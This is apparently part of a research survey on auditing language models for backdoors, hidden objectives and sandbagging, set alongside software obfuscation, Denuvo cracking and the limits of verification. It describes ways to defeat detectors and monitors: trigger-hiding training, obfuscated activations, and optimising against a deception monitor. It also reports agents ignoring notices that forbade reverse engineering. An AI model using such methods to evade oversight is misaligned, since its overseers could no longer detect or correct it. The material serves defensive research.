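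Triggers in models are also less exact than those in software. A program that checks whether 3x + 7 equals 1,000 responds only to 331, but Microsoft found that a model trained to respond to the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars might also respond to just the first few letters of the word. This gives the scanner more chances to find a trigger that works.

A scanner that uses this attention pattern detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, according to figures cited in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). Microsoft warns that its method works best if the trigger always produces the same response. Broad triggers can also defeat it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced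 without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models. The researchers tried the real trigger and roughly 24,000 random tokens on each model, and ranked them by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. An auditor would not know to put the trigger on the list, and can't try every phrase, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token phrases.

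Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use gradients to search for triggers. The methods never recovered a trigger, but they did find other inputs that made the model misbehave, so an input that produces a harmful answer does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. In one model, 97% of the random tokens caused the behaviour.

### Looking for poison in the weights alone

Khilar's method recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. It needs the base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it, and works in three steps:

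1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token.
3. Compare this score with the same token's scores in the clean models, and pick the token that stands out most.

The score in the third step is

z = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores

This comparison is needed because fine-tuning strengthens the response to many of the same tokens whatever the training data. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. With the comparison, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens for a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:". It identified a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in small models.

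Khilar then defeated the method by penalising high scores during the poisoning. The backdoors still worked every time, and the method identified none of their triggers. Restoring all the weights it had examined to their original values also left a backdoor working 97% of the time. The method found a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that carried out the attack. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap between SAE features that detect a known trigger and those that control the response.

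Goworek and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra pairs of small language models, with their weights written as text, and asked it to choose the poisoned or malicious model in each pair. They did not let it run any code.

| What Astra had to identify | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that made a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
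| An adapter with a backdoor, at two reasoning settings | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. Random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of any ability. It would get at least 23 out of 32 right 1% of the time, but the researchers made these 32 comparisons with just four adapters, so the result may depend on which four they used.

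Astra never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour, and even its ten correct answers were based on a mistake. The poisoned model wrote gibberish after the keyword SUDO, and the gibberish included tokens that rarely appear in ordinary text. Astra detected that training had changed the weights for these tokens and mistook them for the trigger. The two models in this test were also trained separately from the start, so they differed far more than a model and its fine-tuned version do.

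*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two reasons why inspecting weights is not like reviewing code. An auditor may not have a clean model for comparison, and researchers have no generally valid way to work out what behaviour a suspicious pattern in the weights causes.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find an objective that other researchers had planted in a language model. These researchers taught the model that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to exploit those biases without admitting it.

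In one experiment, four teams had three days to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can find a hidden objective from the weights alone.

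*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set a harder test, in which some models were trained to do worse than they could on evaluations. The auditors did not know which ones and could not compare a model with its original version. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that prompting alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit many times. It has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

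| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus answers whose first words the agent's helper chooses | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Having the model write the user's messages can reveal what its training data looked like. Some models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation, but when it had the models write the user's messages, they wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the models treated such people and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

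Tools that examine activations helped less, though in one case a sparse autoencoder let the agent find a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. In other cases the agent saw relevant features but drew the wrong conclusion. A stronger agent might make better use of such features. The agent used here, Claude Haiku 4.5, was far from the best model available by late 2026.

The average success rate depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behaviour. It was 51.3% for models that had learned about the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training.

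### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone with limited computing power. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a network for approving loans. The company could secretly sell customers a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits in it.

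One construction works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether the least important digits of the input contain a valid signature. If they do, it returns the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Someone without the key can't forge a signature, so they can't find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes that the signatures are secure and that the auditor can only run the classifiers. An auditor who could read the code might see the signature check, as analysts did with XZ Utils.

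A stronger construction remains undetectable even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a kind of network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training changes only the later layers. The attacker chooses the first-layer weights with a hidden pattern and then trains the network honestly. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program, though nobody has proved this. The guarantee also fails if the customer supplies the random numbers and can check that the company used them.

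This result is far from covering all neural networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that both 2022 constructions that withstand inspection of the weights have only one hidden layer. In one of them, someone without the key can find more powerful input changes than the attacker can.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the proof to some networks with many layers. The first layer multiplies an input x by a random matrix A that turns it into a shorter list of numbers. The attacker creates A together with a secret list of whole numbers z, so that Az is almost zero. Then

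A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so the network gives nearly the same output for two very different inputs. Truly random matrices also have such a z, but finding one is believed to be impractically hard. The altered matrix therefore looks like any other, and even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell whether the attacker knows a z. The proof requires a first layer that training does not change and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and ordinary language models do not meet these conditions.

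Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers who only poison the training labels. Suppose training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind could run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

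The proof assumes that the defender has enough inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not provide these labelled inputs. The proof rules out cryptographic protection for these backdoors, but finding the first trigger can still be very hard.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Training produces many unwanted behaviours that no one intended, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery and the emergent misalignment of models fine-tuned on insecure code.

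Such behaviour could be harder to find than planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models in which a problem arose more gradually. Minder and colleagues found weaker traces after more varied training, which supports this.

In other ways, unplanned behaviour could be easier to find. Nobody has adjusted the weights to defeat a particular detector, as Khilar did, and the cryptographic proofs don't apply because they depend on an attacker who holds a secret. Unplanned behaviour also doesn't need a rare trigger. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in ordinary conversations, for example. This advantage would shrink if a model learned to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

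Failures on planted behaviours are therefore more informative than successes. If a tool misses a behaviour that researchers planted, they can't use it to support a claim that another model has none. When a tool does find the behaviour, the way they planted it may have made it easier to find. AuditBench's agent could also rely on every model having something to find. With an ordinary model, an auditor who finds nothing has to decide whether to keep looking.

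## How long protected software resists analysis

Unlike someone who plants a backdoor and hopes nobody will look for it, companies that sell protected software expect people to analyze it and try to make the work slow and difficult. Game publishers do this to delay illegal copying, and malware authors use many of the same techniques against analysts.

### What protectors do

A protector is a tool that makes a finished program harder to analyse without changing its behaviour. The simplest kind, a packer, compresses or encrypts the program's code and adds a loader that restores the code each time the program starts. An analyst who opens the packed file in a disassembler finds the loader and meaningless bytes. The original instructions must still be in memory to run, so some protectors restore one small block at a time, when the program needs it, and encrypt it again afterwards.

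Other protectors translate part of the program into instructions for a custom virtual machine, a processor that exists only as an interpreter inside the program. Decompilers have no specification for this processor, so the analyst first has to work out what every instruction does. The protector can also change the instruction set in each copy.

Many protectors also check for a debugger. A simple check ends the program when it finds one, but an analyst can remove that check. Spence and colleagues, who wrote 44 protection techniques for SRE-Bench, instead made the results of the checks part of the decryption key. If someone attaches a debugger, the program calculates the wrong key and fails later, with no sign of which check was responsible.

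Obfuscation can also alter the logic of the code. An obfuscator may add false branches behind a condition that always has the same result. For example, the code might test whether x(x + 1) is even. This is true for every whole number x, but a reader has to notice that to know the other branch never runs. An obfuscator may also merge variables, for example by storing 3 and 5 together as 21,474,836,483, which is 3 + 5 × 2³².

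Spence and colleagues accept that no protection can stop people who control their own computer from eventually seeing the code it runs. A protector can only make analysis harder, so its value depends on how long it delays them.

### Games protected by Denuvo

Denuvo is a commercial protector for PC games. In a study published online in 2024, the economist William Volckmann examined 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, an online game shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to heise's *Games*, Volckmann found nothing that explained why some games were cracked (altered to run without Denuvo's authorization) sooner than others, and expensive and well-reviewed games lasted as long as the rest.

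| When a crack appears | Estimated loss of revenue |
|---|---|
| In the first week | 20% |
| After six weeks | 5% |
| After twelve weeks | Almost none |

The first two figures come from Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, which adds that Volckmann estimated sales from user reviews and player numbers. The percentages are therefore rough. They also measure only the revenue lost to a crack at each point, not how many of the 86 games were cracked that early. But they explain why publishers pay for a product they expect people to break. Most of the money comes in during the first weeks, and Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months.

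A few games have lasted far longer. Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory, which Ubisoft released in 2005 with the StarForce protector, resisted analysis for more than a year. People still mention it because it was so unusual, so it is poor evidence of how long protection normally lasts.

By 2026 Denuvo could no longer reliably protect a game for even the first weeks after release. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that new bypasses let people play pirated games on the day of release. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) explains that a bypass leaves the protection in place and answers its security checks from outside the game. Users have to give the bypass deep access to their computer, so many prefer a conventional crack, which changes the game itself.

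An anonymous cracker called voices38 made most of the conventional cracks. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that voices38 and one other cracker released cracks for six games within about a day in early September. Most of these games were not new. Mortal Kombat 1, for example, dated from 2023. Pragmata, a 2026 game, had lasted about a month before it was cracked.

Pirates had previously depended almost entirely on voices38, according to InternetUA. When so few people can do the work, a game may stay protected for years because none of them has worked on it yet. How long protection lasts therefore depends on how many skilled people are interested in the game as well as on how strong the protection is.

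Denuvo sued voices38 on 14 September over 26 games, without knowing who voices38 was. Wilson's *Denuvo seeks to unmask ‘voices38’ in ongoing DRM‑cracking lawsuit* describes the company's later attempt to identify voices38. The group behind the bypasses disbanded after the lawsuit, but Tagliaferri reports in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* that cracks kept appearing.

### Keys hidden in code

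A contest measures survival time more cleanly, because every entry faces the same attackers and is timed from when its code is published. WhibOx has run four contests, in 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024. Designers submit C code that encrypts or signs data with a secret key hidden inside it, and anyone may try to extract the key. The table gives the results of the first three contests.

| Year | What the code does | Entries | Result |
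|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Encrypts data (AES) | 94 | All broken |
| 2019 | Encrypts data (AES) | 27 | 24 broken, 3 unbroken when the contest ended |
| 2021 | Signs data (ECDSA) | 97 | All broken, none lasting more than two days |

The strongest entry in the 2017 contest lasted 28 days, according to *White box cryptography*. This was unusual, since attackers broke 81 of the 94 entries within a day, and the next two best lasted 12 and 11 days. Attackers broke the entries 877 times in all, but only one team broke the winner. As with Denuvo, long survival can depend on whether a few specialists take an interest.

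These programs have to work on any computer, so each must contain everything needed to use its key. The malware Gauss avoided this weakness by taking its key from the victim's computer.

### Experiments with people

Controlled experiments can show how much a protection slows people down, because some participants get the same program without it. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017) gave 15 students two small lottery programs in C, one of them with merged variables. The students had to find the winning numbers in the first program and change the second so that it drew only numbers from 1 to 20.

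| Task | Version | Average time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the winning numbers | Clear | 6.5 minutes | 6 of 6 |
| Find the winning numbers | Obfuscated | 56 minutes | 5 of 7 |
| Change the draw | Clear | 30 minutes | 3 of 7 |
| Change the draw | Obfuscated | 95 minutes | 1 of 7 |

Viticchié and colleagues calculate that merging variables cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time to about a sixth. For the second task, this estimate rests on a single successful student. The 95-minute average also understates the delay, because it includes students who failed and each session lasted only about 105 minutes. Students with obfuscated code spent more of their time running the program and used the debugger more, which suggests merging variables hampers static analysis more than dynamic analysis.

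Two other studies had conflicting results about which changes protect software best. In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) had 74 students attack a racing game and a chat program, with tasks such as giving a car unlimited fuel. Replacing names with random ones hindered the students more than adding false branches did, even though the false branches tripled the length of the code.

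Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 students to predict the output of functions of fewer than 15 lines. The students were right 40% of the time with the original code, 39% with meaningless names, 34% with rearranged control flow and 31% with both. Obfuscation also added about a minute to the average time, which was 140 seconds for the original code. With only about 120 answers for each version, even the gap between 40% and 31% could be due to chance.

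The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A name such as `fuel` shows an attacker where to look in a program of 1,000 lines, but a function of 15 lines doesn't need to be searched. Nguyen and colleagues had also given most of their functions uninformative names, even in the original version. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) makes the related point that obfuscation can work by making the relevant code harder to find, even if that code is no harder to understand. Measures of how complicated the code looks would miss this effect.

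All three experiments used students and source code, so they don't show how long professionals would need with protected binaries. *ShieldedCode* (2026) tested virtual-machine protection with three professionals and 12 graduate students, who needed an average of 12.3 minutes for an unprotected function. In the same study, angr's symbolic execution finished 3% of the functions protected by ShieldedCode and 31% of those protected by VMProtect, a commercial product. ShieldedCode's developers ran this comparison.

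### What protection did to AI agents

Spence and colleagues combined their 44 techniques into eight levels of protection and kept the rest of the build the same. The scores are out of six.

| Public version | Score without protection | Score with protection | Increase in cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | 15.3 times |

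Claude Fable 5.1 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on unprotected programs but was almost useless on protected ones. For GPT-6 Astra, protection mainly raised the cost per point, from $2.15 to $3.18. Among protected programs, GPT-5.6 Sol did best on those that decrypted all their code at the start and worst on those that decrypted it in pieces and tied every decryption to checks for an observer.

Protection may lower solve rates in the public tests partly because those tests limit time and steps. In the internal tests, which had no spending limit, Claude Mythos 5.1 fully solved 53.9% of unprotected binaries on the first attempt and 50% to 53% at each level of protection. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate still fell from 63.5% to between 44% and 50%.

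The researchers wrote the protections themselves and describe them as an early version, so a mature commercial protector might do better. But over half of the techniques have no public implementation, so the agents could not have learned to recognise them from published code.

The researchers added notices asking AI agents not to reverse engineer the program, but this protection failed completely. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the notices immediately, and in one version the notice helped an agent locate the protected code.

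Misleading names may work better. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 took about two and a half minutes to turn an obfuscated program back into correct, readable code. When the researchers planted about ten false names in the program, all of them ended up in the model's output, so an analyst would have readable code with names that misdescribe it. However, the model replaced false names taken from malware with suitable ones of its own.

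### What theory allows

Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can perfectly protect every program. Perfect protection would mean that having the obfuscated code reveals nothing that someone couldn't learn by running the program on chosen inputs. Their proof uses two programs that share long secret numbers a and b:

- C returns b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs that program on a, and returns 1 if the result is b.

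Someone who can only send inputs to C will almost certainly never guess a, so C looks like a program that always returns 0. But anyone who has C's code, however scrambled, can run D on it. D returns 1, which it would not do for a program that always returns 0, so the code reveals something that inputs and outputs could not. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can perfectly protect.

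The proof relies on a specially built program, so other programs may still be possible to protect. It also doesn't show how to extract secrets from ordinary software.

Indistinguishability obfuscation gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, but one adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop and the other calculates n(n + 1)/2. If one of them is obfuscated, no efficient method can determine which it was. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this for all programs, using assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. Their construction is far too slow for something like a game. It also hides only which of the equivalent programs was used, so it can't hide a secret that every program with the same behaviour would reveal.

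### Breaking a protection without understanding the program

Survival times don't measure how long it takes to understand a program. Someone who cracks a game has to get past the protection but can ignore how the game calculates a jump or draws a face, and a bypass doesn't require changing the game at all. Attackers in the WhibOx contests only had to recover the key. Viticchié and colleagues point out that a successful attack proves only that the students understood as much as the attack required.

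SRE-Bench comes closer to measuring understanding, because agents had to complete the same six tasks whether or not the program was protected. Even there, an analyst who gets past the protection still has to do the ordinary reverse engineering.

This limits what the results suggest about neural networks. Researchers can sometimes remove a model's tendency to refuse requests by changing one direction in its activations, but this doesn't explain how the model works, just as removing a game's copy protection doesn't explain how the game works.

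### Obscurity with and without a purpose

Developers deliberately make protected code hard to read. Ordinary training rewards a neural network for its outputs, not for being hard to analyze. Superposition arises because it lets a network store more features, though it may look like an obfuscator's merging of variables. An analyst of obfuscated code can also hope to recover the clear program the obfuscator started from, but an ordinary network never had such a program.

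Training can make a network harder to read if a monitoring method becomes part of the goal. Suppose developers have a monitor that scores a model's activations for signs of deception, and they add that score to the loss:

loss = error on the task + λ × monitor's score

Training can lower the score either by making the model less deceptive or by changing the activations until the monitor no longer detects deception that is still there. The formula rewards both equally, and the developers see the same falling score in either case.

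Khilar produced the second outcome by training backdoored models to hide their triggers from a detector. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that attackers can also do this through a model's input. Against some classifiers that look for harmful activations, the share of attacks detected fell from 100% to zero, while 90% of the attacks still worked. On the harder task of writing database queries, though, the model performed worse when its activations had to look normal.

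Unlike a packer, this kind of training hides the behaviour only from the monitor used in training and from methods that rely on similar signs. Developers can therefore keep some monitors out of training and use them only for checking. But if they keep choosing the training runs that pass those checks, they create a weaker form of the same pressure to hide the behaviour.

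## What no analysis can decide

A proof that a program or network never misbehaves would be better evidence than any monitor or test, because it would cover every input. Mathematicians have known since the early 1950s that no single method can settle such questions for every program. This limit applies directly to binaries but only under certain conditions to neural networks, where the time a proof would take is a bigger obstacle in practice.

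### Rice's theorem and its proof

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. Suppose an algorithm H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs for ever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's prediction, so H is wrong about D.

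Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in a 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose a checker could recognise every program that returns the square of its input. It would also solve the halting problem:

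1. Take any program a and any input i.
2. Write a new program t that receives a number n, runs a on i, ignores the result and then returns n × n.
3. Give the text of t to the checker, without running t.
4. If a stops on i, then t returns squares and the checker answers yes. If a runs for ever, t never returns anything and the checker answers no.

The checker's answer reveals whether a stops on i. No algorithm can do this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

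The same proof works for other properties. Assume that a program that never returns anything lacks the property (if it has the property, use its negation instead). Take any program b that has the property, and let t run a on i and then do whatever b does.

The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, so the byte comparison in a matching decompilation always gives an answer. But no algorithm can decide for every pair of different programs whether they behave alike, so a tool such as Faultless will always fail on some pairs.

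### What this means for binaries

Nigel Horspool and Nenad Marovac showed in 1980 that separating code from data is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for every program. Suppose a program does a long calculation and then jumps to an address. The bytes there are instructions if the calculation ends, but they may be data if it never does. A disassembler that could always tell the two apart would solve the halting problem.

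A decompiler must also determine whether two addresses can refer to the same place in memory, because writing to one would then change what the program reads from the other. William Landi (1992) and G. Ramalingam (1994) proved that no algorithm can always determine this exactly, even if every path through the program is assumed to be possible.

Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that perfect virus detection is impossible. For any detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector labels it harmless. The detector always mislabels this program, because it spreads if labeled harmless and doesn't spread if labeled a virus.

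These proofs assume unlimited memory. A computer with 8 gigabytes has a finite number of possible states, so an analyser could in principle follow a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But there are 2^68,719,476,736 states, so this makes no practical difference.

### Useful answers that are sometimes "unknown"

Despite Rice's theorem, people can still prove properties of particular programs. The price function always stops, for example, because its counter grows by one on each pass until it reaches `n`. Tools that have to accept any program can return "unknown" when they fail, or report everything that might be a problem, including some false alarms.

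Abstract interpretation is the standard theory behind tools that never miss a problem of the kind they check for. The analyser replaces a variable's exact value with a description that covers all the values it could have. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) calls a description sound if it includes every real possibility. It may include impossible ones too. This short program crashes if `x` is 7 when the loop ends:

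```c
int x = 0;
while (more_input())
    x = x + 2;
y = 100 / (x - 7);
```

An analyser that tracks ranges finds that `x` is 0 at first, between 0 and 2 after at most one pass, and between 0 and 4 after at most two. To avoid running forever, it switches to a range that can't grow, such as "any number". That range includes 7, so the analyser warns of a crash that can never happen.

An analyser that tracks only whether numbers are even or odd does better here. `x` starts even, and adding 2 keeps it even, so the description stops changing after one pass. An even number minus 7 is odd and therefore can't be zero, which proves that the division is safe however long the loop runs. On another program, ranges might succeed where this description fails. *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025) notes that ranges also can't express relationships between variables,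 such as x ≤ y, but more elaborate descriptions can.

### When the theorem applies to a neural network

A network that processes an input once does a fixed number of calculations and then stops. A language model with 50,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions has 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4699. Trying them all would answer any question about its output, so every such question is decidable in principle, though nobody could ever finish trying them.

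But a model that can keep writing and reading its own text without limit can use that text as unlimited memory. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed that this is enough to run any program. They reduced a machine that can simulate any program to 2,027 rules for adding symbols to the end of a text, depending on the symbols the machine is currently reading. They then wrote a prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly.

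No algorithm can decide for every input whether such a model will ever stop or write a given word. This result assumes that the output has no length limit and that the model always chooses the most likely token. *Position* (2026) argues that the result also depends heavily on how the system manages the context window. If a provider limits the length of answers, the number of possible runs is finite.

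We can infer little about what a model has learned from its ability to run any program. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proved that even models with random weights have this ability. Unlimited text matters more to it than the network does. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) support this view in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, which showed that a single transformer with limited precision can't do arithmetic on numbers of every length, but that an agent with a separate memory can simulate any program.

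### Why proofs about networks take so long

Even when a question is decidable, answering it may take too long. *Reluplex* (2017) showed that verifying simple properties is NP-complete for networks whose neurons replace negative results with zero. Checking whether a given input breaks a property is quick, but every known method for finding such an input can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

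The reason is that networks can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a puzzle has many conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to be 1. With f again replacing negative results with zero, the network can calculate for each condition

1 − f(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

If the variables are all 0 or 1, the result is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. To require a variable x to be 0, the network uses 1 − x in place of x. A second output sums x − f(2x − 1) over all the variables. For values between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether the network can satisfy every condition with the second output at zero therefore means solving the puzzle, and solving puzzles of this kind is a standard NP-complete problem.

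*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 test networks built from such puzzles with up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out fast answers for many networks.

Most tools first calculate limits for each layer, which is a form of abstract interpretation. They split the question into cases, which risks path explosion, only if those limits are too loose. The limits can become very loose in deeper networks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced a more precise method with simple ranges in parts of two small networks. This loosened the lower limit on the output by up to 5.6 in the network with four layers and by up to 792 in the one with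 six.

### The largest networks verified by 2026

| Networks in the competition | Parameters in each | Result of the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Settled all 186 questions |
| VGGNet16, for recognising images | 138 million | Proved all 18 properties |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Proved 123 of 200 properties |

Some of the ACAS Xu questions originally took days or never finished, but three tools have now answered each one in under two minutes. The VGGNet16 result is impressive given the network's size, but each of the 18 proofs covers only small changes to one picture. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. That result needs checking because ACT gave wrong answers elsewhere and the test's designers had removed most of the cases that could expose a false proof.

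A tool can report that it has proved something when it hasn't. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which researchers had Claude Code write over two months, came second and gave no such answers. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. The competition's organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check.

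Language models are much harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, would still choose the same next token if the numbers representing its input tokens shifted slightly. The method confirmed this for 45 of 50 texts when it compared only the 20 most likely tokens, but for only 20 texts when it compared the whole vocabulary. It also relied on an error estimated from samples and doubled for safety, so the result is not a full proof. The shifts were at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so each check covered only one real text.

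*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) formally checks safety classifiers built on models as large as Llama-3.1-8B, but the checks cover regions of the models' internal representations, not texts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a guaranteed limit on the probability of an unsafe output instead of certainty that outputs are safe. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

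### Finding the smallest circuit

Interpretability researchers face similar limits when they look for circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses networks made of plain layers of neurons. Transformers also contain such layers.

| Task | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most k neurons that gives the same output by itself | NP-complete | Believed to be harder still |
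| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| Find a circuit with at least one neuron that it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |

The problem remains hard for networks with few layers. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit even close to the smallest possible size.

The fast task is easy because a researcher can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the right output and needs that neuron, but may contain many others it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known automatic method succeeds because it solves roughly this easier task. This would also explain why the circuits such methods find are often too large or fail on other inputs.

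These results also describe the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes small circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way.

### The argument that nobody can verify AI

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to verify whether an AI system that can run any program is aligned, meaning it behaves as people want. It also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. An AI system could therefore be safe even if its safety can't be proved within the chosen rules.

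The theorems are correct, but they don't support such a broad conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible system, but a developer needs a proof for only one system and can choose which one to build. Gödel's theorem means that some safe designs may not be provably safe, but a developer can choose one that is. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes an earlier argument of this kind and finds that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether such questions are decidable.

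Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models. They conclude that developers should build a guarantee of alignment into a system's architecture and ensure that the system always stops after a finite number of steps. A limit on steps makes questions about the system decidable, but not necessarily answerable in practice, as the 10^4699 inputs show.

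Ordinary software provides a better argument for building systems to be verifiable. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification. They had written its roughly 8,700 lines of C with the proof in mind. The proof was possible even though program behaviour is undecidable in general.

Developers can also make networks easier to verify by adding the calculated limits on the output to the training loss, which favours weights that keep those limits tight. Sound limits hold for any weights, so a network can't learn to fool this calculation as it can a monitor.

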